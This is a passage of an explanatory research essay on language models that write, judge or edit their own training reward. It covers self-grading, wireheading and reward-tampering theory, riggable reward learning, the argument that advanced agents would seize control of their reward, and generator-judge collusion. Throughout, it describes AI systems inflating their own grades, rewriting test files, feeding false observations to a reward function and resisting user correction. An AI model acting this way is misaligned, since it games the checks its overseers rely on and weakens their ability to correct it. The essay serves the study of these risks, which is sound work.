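# Conflicts of interest when a model writes, judges or edits the reward it is trained on

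## What it means for a model to set its own reward

In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, the attempt receives a numerical score called the reward, and a training procedure adjusts the system so that it makes high-scoring kinds of attempts more often. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use this method after an earlier phase in which the model learns to predict text. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because they treat it as a rule for producing answers or actions.

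Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, set out a typical round. The policy receives a prompt, say a school arithmetic problem, and writes several answers, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Something scores each answer. The procedure then subtracts the average score of the group from each answer's own score:

A_i = r_i − r̄

Here r_i is the reward of answer i, r̄ is the group's mean reward, and A_i is the answer's advantage. If four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25, so the first answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each of the others has −0.25. The procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. Each token of an answer with a positive advantage becomes a little more likely at its position, and each token of an answer with a negative advantage becomes a little less likely.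 After many rounds, the model writes more of whatever scored well. The calculation doesn't depend on why an answer scored well, so an answer that got its 1 by a trick changes the weights as much as one that got it by sound reasoning.

The source of the score matters a great deal. When a problem has a known answer, a short program can compare the policy's final number with that answer. This is ground truth, a check of correctness that the policy cannot influence. But most of what people want from a language model has no answer key. Human raters can score essays or medical advice, but they are slow and expensive, and developers have increasingly let language models do the scoring. This creates a conflict of interest when a model is trained on scores that it, or a closely related model, supplies.

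Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure, and it can happen whoever supplies the reward. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) reports a mild case at the AI company Anthropic. An assistant trained for too long against a model-made score for harmlessness began adding boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its replies to hostile prompts. Reward tampering is a narrower term, for when the policy raises its reward by changing the code, parameters, feedback or inputs that produce it. The older word for this is wireheading, after experiments in which rats with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres stimulated themselves compulsively instead of looking for food.

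Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, distinguish wireheading from other reward hacking by what failed. In most reward hacking, the measurement works as designed but was designed to capture the wrong thing. In wireheading, the agent interferes with how the reward is computed or observed. They think a badly specified reward needs a better specification, whereas wireheading calls for an architecture in which the agent cannot control its own reward signal.

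### Author, judge and editor

A model can help set its own reward in three ways. It can write the scoring rule (the author), apply the rule to answers (the judge), or change an existing rule, dataset or score (the editor).

An author may write reward code, tasks, tests or a rubric, which is a list of criteria for scoring an answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) shows what the job looks like in practice. Its instructions ask for 7 to 20 criteria per question, each with a weight. For a question about stones in the ureter, one essential criterion is that the answer names non-contrast helical CT as the most sensitive scan. Essential criteria weigh 5, important ones 3 or 4, optional matters of style 1 or 2, and common mistakes −1 or −2. The reward is then a weighted sum, which *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) writes as

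r(x, y) = Σ w_k · s(c_k, x, y)

where x is the question, y the answer, c_k the k-th criterion, w_k its weight and s the score on that criterion.

Whoever writes a rubric can change which answers training favours by changing only the weights. For example, a rubric might give 5 points for naming the right scan, 3 for explaining what the scan detects and 1 for stating the final answer in the expected format. An answer that gets the medicine right but ignores the format earns 8, while one that names the wrong scan and earns only the format point gets 1. If the author swaps the weights for the scan and the format, the first answer falls to 4 and the second rises to 5. Training then pushes the policy towards well-formatted answers that are medically wrong, even though the judge applies every criterion correctly.

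Rentschler and Roberts use a language model as the judge. They show it the problem and the policy's solution, ask "Is the answer correct?", and use the logarithm of the probability it assigns to "Yes" as the reward. This kind of judge is attractive because it needs no answer key, but the danger is that the policy is rewarded for anything that makes "Yes" more probable, even if its solution is wrong.

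A model's edits to its reward or training data can be sanctioned or unsanctioned. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes a sanctioned form, in which a model can "self-modify its own training set" by adding examples that it has generated and scored. *MetaRubric* (2026) deals with edits to the scoring rubric. Before seeing a proposed revision, a reference panel applies the original criteria to held-out answers, without access to the training reward. This provides a fixed standard for comparison with the revision. An unsanctioned edit could occur when a coding agent's workspace contains the test files that determine its reward. File permissions may allow the agent both to repair the program and to rewrite the tests, even though it was only asked to repair the program.

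### Degrees of kinship

The model that supplies the reward can be more or less similar to the policy, whichever role it holds. At one extreme, a live judge runs on the policy's current weights, so each training step that changes the policy also changes the judge. A frozen judge stays fixed. It may be a snapshot of the policy from before training began, another model from the same developer, or an unrelated model. An intermediate case is when one generation of a model supplies the scores that train the next.

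| Kinship to the policy | Does it change as the policy trains? | Role | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same current weights | At every update | Judge | Live self-evaluation in Rentschler and Roberts |
| Frozen copy | No | Judge | Snapshot from the start of training in Rentschler and Roberts |
| Same model family | No | Judge | Pretrained feedback model in Bai and colleagues |
| Predecessor of the policy | Once per generation | Judge, editor of data and, in one variant, author of prompts | Successive models in Yuan and colleagues |

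A frozen copy cannot grow more lenient during training, but it starts with the policy's blind spots, and a policy under enough pressure can learn to exploit them. A live judge has the same blind spots and can also drift. Whether the drift adds much is an empirical question, and in one comparison on school mathematics, Rentschler and Roberts found little difference between the live judge and the frozen copy. The arrangements at the top of the table are therefore not necessarily the most dangerous.

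### How the arrangement became ordinary

In 2022, several steps still separated the policy from its reward. Bai and colleagues had people write 16 short principles for the reinforcement learning stage. The assistant under training produced pairs of replies to harmful prompts. A second model related to the assistant, typically a pretrained one that had not been through the assistant's training, then picked the less harmful reply in each pair according to a randomly drawn principle. Bai and colleagues trained a separate preference model on these 182,831 choices and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, and this preference model supplied the reward.

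Yuan and colleagues deliberately removed most of this distance in January 2024, little more than a year later. They argued that a frozen reward model becomes the bottleneck because it cannot improve as the policy does. They started from Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, and first trained it on human-written answers and examples of grading. To make the grading examples, they used a version of the model trained only on the answers, and kept the gradings that ranked answers as human raters had. The trained model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded each answer out of five three times, and the researchers averaged the grades. They paired the best answer with the worst and trained the next model to prefer the best, using direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from such pairs without a separate reward model. They then used the second model's grades to train a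 third in the same way.

With GPT-4 as the judge, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.94% in the first generation to 15.38% in the second and 20.44% in the third. The model's grades also came to agree more closely with human rankings. Both measurements came from outside the training loop, which matters because a rise in the model's own grades would not have been evidence of improvement. The model did not improve in mathematics or logical reasoning, however, and three generations are too few to show what happens over a long run. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a survey from the end of that year, noted that using one model as both policy and reward model makes it harder to ensure accurate rewards.

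Large developers have used models to judge their own outputs during training. In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, and its Kimi site describes "a self-judging mechanism where the model acts as its own critic" on tasks that no program can check, such as writing a research report. Moonshot also trains the critic on the model's attempts at tasks a program can check, which ties the critic to ground truth at least in those domains.

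DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, went further with the model series described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). For tasks that are hard to verify, it dropped the conventional separate reward model and had the policy do the judging. In the report's terms, "the actor network natively functions as the GRM", or generative reward model, a judge that reasons in text before it scores. DeepSeek uses reinforcement learning to train the policy to judge as well as answer, with rubrics and a small set of human annotations. It claims that merging the roles gives "highly robust scoring" but gives no measurement alongside the claim. This training produces specialist models, and the final model then learns by imitating more than ten of them, so any leniency a specialist picked up would reach the released system indirectly.

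### A reward author with nothing at stake

A language model can write rewards without a conflict of interest. In *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 wrote reward code for simulated robots, including a five-fingered hand that learned to spin a pen. It wrote 16 candidate reward functions from the simulator's source code and a description of the task. Reinforcement learning trained a controller on each candidate, and an external fitness function, such as a test of whether the robot had done the task, scored the trained controllers. GPT-4 then received the best candidate with a summary of its training and wrote 16 revisions. Each run had five such iterations. Across 29 simulated environments, the resulting rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of tasks.

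This setup avoids a conflict of interest because training changes only the controller, which has no part in writing the reward. GPT-4's weights stay the same, and it improves only by reading the feedback in its prompt. If it writes a function that gives reward regardless of what the controller does, the controller can collect that reward even after dropping the pen. The fitness function then gives the result a low score, and the search discards the reward function.

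The fitness function is a second safeguard, but removing it need not create a conflict of interest. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) removed it in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, where a language model writes the reward functions and also invents the metrics used to choose among them. They report that the average candidate fails and that good ones appear only over many runs. These failures are ordinary errors, because if the model picks a metric that scores a bad candidate too highly, nothing in the procedure makes it more likely to pick such a metric again.

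### Selection and motive

A conflict of interest comes from a person's position, whether or not it affects their conduct. A judge who owns shares in the defendant company has one even if her ruling is impeccable. Likewise, a model has a conflict of interest over a reward when it helps determine the reward and the reward determines what the model, or its successor, becomes. The model may or may not then score leniently, and there are two quite different ways it could come to do so.

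The first route requires no motive. Africa and Ting had models write an answer and then grade it between 0 and 1, and in one condition the grade was the reward. Suppose the policy writes four equally poor summaries and grades them 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 and 1.0. By the arithmetic from the beginning of the section, the mean is 0.75, so the last attempt has an advantage of 0.25 and the others have negative advantages. Training makes the tokens of the last attempt more likely, including the grade of 1.0. After enough repetitions, the model gives itself top marks. This only requires that the grades vary and the reward tracks them, so it can happen even if the model doesn't know it is in training.

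*RewardVerse* (2026), a system for scoring generated videos, is designed to avoid the same problem. Part of its training reward depends on the gap between the scores of the video people preferred and the other video. A scorer trained directly on that reward could raise it just by widening the gap, without becoming better calibrated. *RewardVerse* therefore trains the scorer on a different signal, one tied to human judgements.

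How directly training selects for leniency depends on which tokens the training step reinforces. In Africa and Ting's condition, the grade is part of what training reinforces, so training selects for leniency directly. In Rentschler and Roberts's set-up, the update includes only the answer's tokens, and the judge's "Yes" is used only to set the reward. Training therefore favours answers that draw a "Yes", such as those padded with assurances that "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". The live judge may still become more lenient as a by-product, because it shares the weights being trained.

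In the second route, a model that understood its situation and had preferences about what happens to it might deliberately bias its grades. Africa and Ting raise this possibility for future systems, which could inflate grades to influence whether a developer deploys them, even when the grades have no direct effect on reward. They offer it as a caution, and their experiments, on two models of seven and eight billion parameters, were not designed to detect it. The distinction still matters in practice, because cutting the link between grade and reward stops the selection of lenient grades but would do little about a model that cared how its grades were used.

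Both routes differ from plain error. Some of the models that Africa and Ting trained overrated their own summaries even when the grade did not affect the reward. Such errors may do a lot of damage, but they do not come from a stake in the outcome. To find the effect of the stake, one has to compare the same judge with and without it.

### Whether an inflated grade is tampering

Africa and Ting call grade inflation wireheading, and it fits their definition. They count an action as task-focused if it affects the observed reward only by changing the state of the world, for instance by producing a better summary. Writing "1.0" under a bad summary is not task-focused, because it changes the observed reward without changing the summary.

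One could reasonably object that a model that awards itself full marks is doing ordinary reward hacking, made possible by a bad reward. The designers asked for a grade and in effect announced that the grade would be the reward, and the model did not alter code, open files or override anyone. The disagreement depends on what the grade was for. Inflating it corrupts a measurement if the grade was meant to report quality, but not if it was just another output to be scored.

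Africa and Ting have the stronger argument about the remedy, because a more carefully worded grading prompt leaves the incentive in place, and someone has to stop the model from setting its own grade. The objection seems stronger on what the behaviour shows about a model's character. A model that gives itself a generous grade when asked for one has not shown that it would rewrite a test file it was never asked to touch. It is therefore safer to call the first behaviour grade inflation and reserve "tampering" for changes to parts of the reward process that nobody asked the model to write.

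## Theory: when a learner gains by changing its reward

Most of the theory of reward tampering comes from before language models routinely graded their own work. It covers when an idealised agent, which always chooses the actions with the highest expected reward, would get more by changing its reward than by doing its task. The results are fairly easy to prove, but it is much less clear how far they apply to a language model, which learns by trial and error in training and may not be aiming at reward at all.

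### A reward function the agent can change

The usual mathematical model is a Markov decision process. At each time step t, the world is in some state S_t and the agent takes an action A_t. The next state depends only on the current state and the action. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and the agent tries to maximize the sum of these numbers. In the textbook version, the agent cannot change the reward function.

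Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, dropped that assumption. Their reward function has adjustable settings, written Θ, which can differ from one step to the next. At step t the agent observes the reward

R_t = R(S_t; Θ_t)

The designer wants the agent to maximise R(S_t; Θ*) instead, where Θ* stands for the settings that express the intended task. The settings at the next step depend on the current settings, the intended settings (because a user may correct mistakes) and the state. They also depend on the agent's action, which makes tampering possible.

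Their example is a gridworld, a simple game on a board of square tiles. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds about, and the user wants diamonds in a goal area. The reward is

R_t = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

where each setting is either +1 or −1. The game starts with a mistake, because it rewards rocks instead of diamonds. If the agent passes over the user's tile, the user corrects the settings to +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. But the board also has a tile for each setting, and the agent can flip a setting by stepping on its tile.

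Suppose the goal area holds one diamond and one rock. The agent earns −1 + 1 = 0 per step from them under the initial settings, and 1 − 1 = 0 after the user's correction. If the agent avoids the user and steps once on the diamond setting, both settings are +1 and it earns 2 per step from the same two objects. The strategy with the highest observed reward is therefore to change the diamond setting and collect both diamonds and rocks.

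Everitt and colleagues define tampering as breaking the conditions that the designer relies on, in this case that the agent neither walks around the user nor visits the tiles that hold the settings. The mathematics alone doesn't distinguish those tiles from any others, so someone has to decide which part of the world counts as the reward function. Two people can therefore agree on everything a model did and still disagree about whether an inflated self-grade is tampering.

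### How to read a causal influence diagram

A causal influence diagram shows the variables in a decision problem and the arrows between them. Squares are the agent's decisions, diamonds are the quantities it maximises, and circles are the other variables. A solid arrow from one variable to another means that the first can affect the second. A dotted arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent knows the first variable's value when it decides.

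In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) give the example of a system that picks posts to maximise a user's clicks. Their diagram of the problem has an arrow from posts to clicks, because people click on what interests them. It also has a route from posts to the user's opinions and on to clicks, because polarising posts might make the user click more predictably. If the arrows lead from the system's decision through opinions to clicks, then influencing opinions may be an instrumental goal, meaning one worth achieving as a means to another. For problems with a single decision, they proved that no test based on the diagram alone can do better. There is never an incentive to influence opinions without such a route, and whenever the route exists, some choice of numbers for the effects along the arrows creates one.

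In a causal influence diagram, a system can use a variable to reach its goal only if a path of arrows leads from its decision through that variable to the goal. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that recommends a calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. The user's physical activity affects their fitness, so the system would give better advice if it knew how active the user was. But no arrow leads from the recommendation to physical activity, so the system cannot improve fitness by changing activity.

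In the model with a modifiable reward function, the agent's first action A₁ can reach the next reward R₂ by two routes:

A₁ → S₂ → R₂

A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂

The designer wants the agent to take the route through S₂, where it earns reward by moving a diamond. The route through Θ₂ is tampering. A coding agent that can edit its own tests has the same two routes.

A diagram can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists. The route through Θ₂ shows that tampering might increase the agent's reward, but whether it does depends on the specific rewards and probabilities. For example, an agent whose reward function already gives the maximum in every state gains nothing by changing it. Everitt and colleagues therefore claim only that a standard agent "may" have an instrumental goal to tamper.

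### Judging the future by the present reward function

One could try to stop tampering by locking the reward function away. Everitt and colleagues doubt that this would keep working as agents become more capable, and prefer to change what the agent maximises. When a standard agent plans at step k, it adds up

R(S_t; Θ_t)

over all future steps t. Under their remedy, current-reward-function optimisation, it adds up

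R(S_t; Θ_k)

instead. It scores every future it considers with the settings in force now, at step k, whatever the settings would be by then. They credit the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed it in 2007 for programs that can rewrite their own code.

With this change, future settings no longer affect the reward the agent is maximising. Flipping the diamond setting doesn't raise its plan's score, because the agent still scores the plan with the old setting. The agent might have done better if the present setting had been different, but that setting was in place before it acted, and no action can change what it was then.

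Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, tried this in another version of the game, where the agent can push a word that determines which objects earn reward. The standard agent quickly learned to push the word so that it could earn reward from rocks, which are more plentiful than diamonds. An agent using the current reward function did not, and although it received less observed reward, it did much better at collecting diamonds.

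The remedy stops the agent from tampering for a higher score, but can give it a reason to resist correction. The agent's later actions affect the world and will follow whatever reward function it has then. An agent that takes this into account can gain by protecting its present reward function from change. In the rocks-and-diamonds game, it avoids the user, so its reward function keeps the initial mistake and it gathers rocks.

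Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that plans as if its current reward function would guide all its future actions. It gains nothing by avoiding the user, so it accepts the correction and gathers diamonds. But it doesn't protect its reward function from accidents. They think the choice between the two designs depends on whether protection from accidents or openness to correction matters more.

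These results also require that the reward function affect the world only through the agent's actions. That would fail if, for example, others could read the reward function, because the agent might then change it to convince them that it would cooperate. The reward for a step must also depend on the state of the world and not on the settings at that step. For the agent that plans around future changes, the settings must carry no information about what the world will do next.

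The agent may also leave the reward function alone and feed it false information. In another version of the game, the agent can add fake diamonds to its observations, and the reward function counts them as real. A language model acting as a judge has the same weakness if it reads only the policy's own account of its actions. Everitt and colleagues suggest basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. This works only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs correctly.

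Current-reward-function optimisation would be hard to apply directly to the training of language models. It is simplest for an agent that plans by predicting possible futures and scoring them with a reward function it can consult, and the training round described earlier involves no such planning. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter expected methods that learn without a model of the world to be harder to convert. A developer can still break the link between changing the reward and gaining from it from outside the learner, for example by scoring code with a copy of the tests saved before the attempt began, or by using decoupled approval, which collects feedback on an action chosen independently of the one the agent takes.

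### When manipulation always wins

In the gridworld, the agent has to walk to the right tile before tampering pays. Africa and Ting prove a stronger result for an agent that can manipulate its reward at any moment. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. A reward n steps away counts for γⁿ times its face value. The proof rests on three assumptions:

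- The manipulating action brings an expected observed reward of 1, whatever the state of the world.
- Every honest action brings an expected observed reward of at most r_task, which is less than 1.
- The manipulating action is available in every state.

The lemma is that an optimal agent then always manipulates, whatever the value of γ. To prove it, they first work out what the agent gets by manipulating at every step:

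1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

No strategy can do better, because no step can pay more than 1. Now suppose the agent takes one honest action and behaves optimally afterwards. It gets at most r_task for the honest step and at most γ/(1 − γ) for everything that follows. The difference is at least

1/(1 − γ) − r_task − γ/(1 − γ) = 1 − r_task

which is greater than zero because r_task is less than 1. So the agent loses by taking even one honest step.

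For example, suppose honest work earns at most 0.6 per step and the discount factor is 0.9.

| Strategy | Total discounted reward |
|---|---|
| Manipulate at every step | 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 |
| One honest step, then manipulate | at most 0.6 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.6 |
| Honest at every step | at most 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6 |

The discount factor cancels out of the final difference, so making the agent short-sighted doesn't remove the incentive to manipulate. Even with γ = 0, when only the next reward counts, manipulation earns 1 and honesty earns at most 0.6.

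The lemma assumes that manipulation earns a reward of 1 in every state, though, and honesty can be better when it doesn't. Suppose the agent has to spend three steps earning nothing before it can manipulate. With γ = 0.9, manipulation is then worth 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29, which is still more than the 6 that honesty can earn. With γ = 0.5, manipulation is worth only 0.25, while honesty can earn up to 1.2. Or suppose an audit catches half of all manipulations and sets their reward to 0. Manipulation then earns 0.5 on average, so an agent that could earn 0.6 honestly does better by being honest.

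A model that grades itself meets the assumptions almost exactly. In the decision process that Africa and Ting use to describe this case, the state is the prompt and the conversation so far. An action is a pair (y, g), where y is the answer and g is a grade between 0 and 1, and the reward is g. The model can write g = 1 under any answer to any prompt, whereas honest grades would average less than 1 as long as the model makes mistakes. By the lemma, the optimal action is therefore (y, 1).

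The lemma does not determine the answer y, because a careful answer with a grade of 1 earns exactly as much as nonsense with a grade of 1. It therefore predicts inflated grades but not whether the answers will get worse, so Africa and Ting had to run an experiment to find out. The lemma also makes no prediction for tasks so easy that honest work already earns 1, since the gap 1 − r_task is then zero.

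### Choosing which reward to learn

An agent can also influence a reward that is still being worked out, for example when it learns what people want by asking them or writes the rubric for its own task. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward function while maximising it.

A learning process is riggable if the agent's choice of actions can change which reward function it should expect to end up with. A process is uninfluenceable if facts outside the agent's control determine the reward function, so that the agent's actions can only reveal what that function is. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, but some unriggable processes still let the agent influence the reward function in another way.

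In their example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as her goal. Being a banker is easier and earns a reward of 10 if banking is her goal, while being a doctor earns 1 if medicine is her goal. If both parents would give the same answer and the child doesn't know what it is, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either of them only tells her a fact. But if she knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father will say "doctor", the process is riggable, because she can choose her goal by choosing whom to ask. She asks her mother because banking earns the higher reward.

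She would ask her mother even if doing so carried a penalty of 1 whichever goal she ended up with, because she would still get 10 − 1 = 9, compared with 1 from asking her father. Yet the penalty makes asking her mother the worse choice whether the right goal is banking or medicine, so she gives up reward under either goal in order to end up with the easier one.

An agent can also rig the learning process by refusing to learn. Armstrong and colleagues built a gridworld in which the agent could ask a parent or go straight for the money or the stethoscope. When both parents would have said "doctor", the trained agent asked neither and took the money. Without an answer, it treated its goal as half banker and half doctor, so it counted the money as worth half of 10, or 4.9 after the small cost of moving. Under the correct goal it earned −0.1, and fetching the stethoscope would have earned it 0.9.

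Unriggable processes have problems too. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a reward if its side wins. Before the flip, it can choose to reverse the rule, so that it gets the reward if its side loses. This doesn't change the expected reward function, since either way the reward is equally likely to be for white winning or for black winning. But losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one, so the agent reverses the rule.

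A model that writes its own rubric is much like the child, if it can choose between demanding criteria and easy ones. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the remedy with an agent told to maximise the reward written in an envelope. The agent cannot influence the reward if someone wrote it an hour ago, but it can write the reward itself if the instruction refers to whatever the envelope will contain in an hour. It loses that influence again if the instruction refers to what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on. A developer could likewise fix a rubric before training starts, or use the one that an untrained copy of the model would have written.

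Making a process uninfluenceable also makes it less flexible. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running, so its designers must settle a great deal in advance. Current-reward-function optimisation has a similar difficulty, since one version of the agent was safe from tampering but resisted the user's corrections.

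### The claim that advanced agents will intervene

The results above give conditions under which a learner gains by tampering with its reward. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue for the stronger conclusion that a sufficiently advanced agent can be expected to intervene in how its reward is provided. Their agent has to infer from experience what its reward depends on.

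Suppose a coding agent has received a reward whenever its program worked and the testing software reported a pass. Its experience fits the hypothesis that working programs bring reward and the hypothesis that reported passes do equally well. In Cohen and colleagues' terms, the report is a message and the working program is its referent, the thing the message is about. They argue that no observation could refute the hypothesis that the message brings reward, because the agent learns about its goal only through messages.

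The agent could test the hypotheses by leaving a program broken and altering the report. If the agent still receives the reward, that supports the hypothesis about the report. If someone notices and blocks the reward, that doesn't count against the hypothesis, because the altered report never got through. An agent that finds the hypothesis plausible would have a reason to stop people from interfering with the reports.

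Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* lists six assumptions behind the conclusion. Roughly, the agent must be at least as good as people at thinking up hypotheses about its environment, and must plan rationally when it is unsure which is true. It must not start with a strong bias against the hypothesis about the message, and must give up little to test it. Some course of action available to it must let it take control of the reward, and it must be able to overcome the people who would stop it. In an article for The Decoder, the researchers wrote that deploying such an agent "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity". The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* reports that they expect it to outcompete people for resources such as energy.

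The assumption about bias seems especially uncertain for language models. Before reinforcement learning begins, they have learned from vast amounts of text in which people mostly care about things other than reward signals. That might bias a model strongly towards ordinary goals such as working programs, but nobody can derive the strength of that bias from the theory. The argument also assumes that the agent plans towards a goal it has inferred from its rewards, and the main objection is to this assumption.

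### Whether trained models pursue reward

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reinforcement learning does not generally produce agents that pursue reward. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses the reward when it must choose between getting the reward and completing the task. An agent can earn a lot of reward in training without meeting this definition.

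His argument starts from the premise that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. When a robot receives a reward for putting rubbish in a bin, it is probably processing information about rubbish and bins, so training strengthens its tendencies to notice rubbish, pick it up and carry it. If no thought about reward contributed to the action, training has no such thought to strengthen.

Suppose the robot later works out that pressing a certain button delivers reward. Pressing it would make the robot more inclined to press buttons in future and less inclined to collect rubbish. Turner argues that if the robot cares about clearing rubbish, it will therefore leave the button alone. In effect, it judges the button by its current values, as in current-reward-function optimisation, although nobody designed it to. The same difficulty follows. Turner quotes Quintin Pope's remark that such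 an AI would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop other people from changing its values.

Turner also answers two common arguments for the opposite view. The proofs that some learning algorithms converge on the policy with the highest reward require conditions that real agents don't meet, such as exploring every option. An agent that never tries wireheading need not learn to do it. Turner also argues that selecting agents for getting reward need not produce agents that want it, because training selects just as strongly for anything that goes along with reward, such as clearing rubbish. He points out that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures whose main aim is to maximise it.

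These arguments are strongest against the idea that reward must become an agent's goal simply because training uses it, and weaker as predictions about any particular system. In a note added in 2023, Turner limits the essay to methods that adjust a policy directly from its rewards, without a model of the world. The training round described earlier uses such a method. He accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises reward by definition, would wirehead. He also wrote that he had not yet analysed what changes when the agent starts out as a pretrained language model.

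*When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern Branwen disagreed with Turner, arguing that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do optimise reward, and asks for proofs or experiments that would settle the matter. The clearest case for Branwen's view is agents that search possible futures for the highest predicted reward, since the prediction directly determines what they do.

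*Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the states an agent tries to bring about from the measure of success that shapes the agent. After training stops, the agent can still pursue the states it learned to pursue, but the measure no longer shapes it. In a system that keeps learning while in use, the measure continues to shape the agent as it pursues its goals. On this view, part of the dispute over whether reward is the target is about wording, because the claim can be true of the training procedure but false of the model it produces.

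Pretraining seems to be the most serious gap in Turner's argument. His robot had no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen, but a language model has already read about rewards, graders and programs that cheat on tests. While solving a problem, it might reason about what the grader is likely to check, and if the answer then scores well, training makes such reasoning more common. This removes one reason to think that language models won't become reward optimisers in Turner's sense, but it doesn't show that they will, since a model might think about graders only as a way of finishing its tasks.

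### Optimal agents and trained models

The theorems concern optimal policies, meaning those that no other policy beats on expected reward. They show that if an agent maximises observed reward, can influence the process that produces it, and gets more reward by manipulating that process than by honest work, then its optimal policy is to manipulate. Preventing this requires blocking that influence, making manipulation yield less reward than honest work, or changing what the agent maximises.

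A trained model may be far from optimal. Whether it learns to manipulate its reward depends partly on whether it ever happens to try the manipulation during training, which has no effect on what the optimal policy is. A model that grades itself will sooner or later write a high grade through ordinary sampling, but rewriting a test file may be much rarer. If a policy did so by chance once in a million attempts, there would be only about a 10% chance of its happening even once in 100,000 training attempts.

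Self-grading remains a concern under Turner's account, because training can select for high grades even if the model never cares about reward. His account and the lemma predict the same behaviour in that training set-up, but their predictions can differ when the same model later meets a different opportunity, such as a test file it could edit. A reward optimiser would edit the file if that raised its reward, whereas a model with only a habit of writing high grades might not.

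*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) makes a similar distinction formally, between incentives and intentions. In the diagrams, there is an incentive to control something if an optimal policy would benefit from controlling it, whereas an agent's intention depends on its reasons for choosing its actual policy. One cannot infer the intention from the incentive, or from a high score that several motives could have produced.

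Theory about shutdown has the same gap. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, reviews proofs that agents tend to avoid being shut down, and notes that they either concern optimal policies or assume that the trained agent has learned some goal consistent with its training. Clark considers it an open empirical question whether the most advanced trained systems represent shutdown as undesirable. The corresponding question about reward is also open.

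## Theory: how a generator and its judge come to collude

Suppose a developer trains a model on scores from a judge, and the scores keep rising while the answers get no better by any outside measure. Policy and judge have then settled on behaviour that raises the reward at the developer's expense. That is collusion in the sense used here, whether or not either of them intended it. Four processes can produce it:

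- **Trained grades.** The update that reinforces an answer also reinforces the words of the grade or rubric, so the model learns to write generous ones.
- **Shared weights.** The update covers only the answers, but a live judge runs on the same weights and changes with them.
- **Shared blind spots.** The judge stays as it was, and the policy finds wrong answers that the judge accepts.
- **Deliberate coordination.** A model recognises itself, or a close relative, in the other role and favours it on purpose.

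The process matters because a remedy for one can leave another untouched. Freezing the judge, for example, does nothing about its blind spots.

### When the update includes the grade

Suppose a model writes an answer and then a grade of either 1.0 or 0.5, and the grade is the reward. Whatever it answered, it is equally likely to pick either grade. A language model assigns each possible next token a number called a logit, and a higher logit makes the token more likely. Training pushes each logit by the advantage of what the model wrote, multiplied by how strongly that logit affects the log-probability of writing it.

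The mean reward is 0.75, so a grade of 1.0 has an advantage of 0.25 and a grade of 0.5 has an advantage of −0.25. The effect of the higher grade's logit is 0.5 when the model writes 1.0 and −0.5 when it writes 0.5. Each happens half the time, so the expected push on that logit is

0.5 × 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (−0.25) × (−0.5) = 0.125

More generally, if the model writes the higher grade with probability q and the two grades differ by d, the push is q(1 − q)d, which here is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. The push weakens as the higher grade becomes common (at q = 0.9 it is 0.045), but it never changes direction. A good answer is as likely as a bad one to precede a grade of 1.0, so the pushes on the answer's tokens cancel out on average and give no useful signal.

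A model whose grades carry some information has the same problem. Suppose half its answers are good, and it gives 1.0 to 75% of the good ones and 25% of the bad ones, and 0.5 to the rest. Good answers then receive 0.875 on average and bad ones 0.625, so training pushes the model towards good answers with a strength of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.0625. But the average push towards giving the higher grade is stronger, at 0.75 × 0.25 × 0.5, or about 0.094. As the model comes to give every answer 1.0, good and bad answers receive the same reward, and training stops favouring better answers.

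Training therefore moves in small steps towards the top marks that are optimal under Africa and Ting's lemma. The same arithmetic applies to a model that writes its own rubric, if the update includes the rubric's tokens. If the model is equally likely to write an easy rubric that yields 1.0 or a demanding one that yields 0.5, the push towards the easy one is again 0.125.

### When policy and judge share weights

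A developer can leave the grade's tokens out of the update. To see what remains, write θ for the model's weights, π_θ(y) for the probability that the policy writes answer y, and r_θ(y) for the score that the live judge gives it. The slope of the expected reward has two parts:

E[ r_θ(y) ∇ log π_θ(y) ] + E[ ∇ r_θ(y) ]

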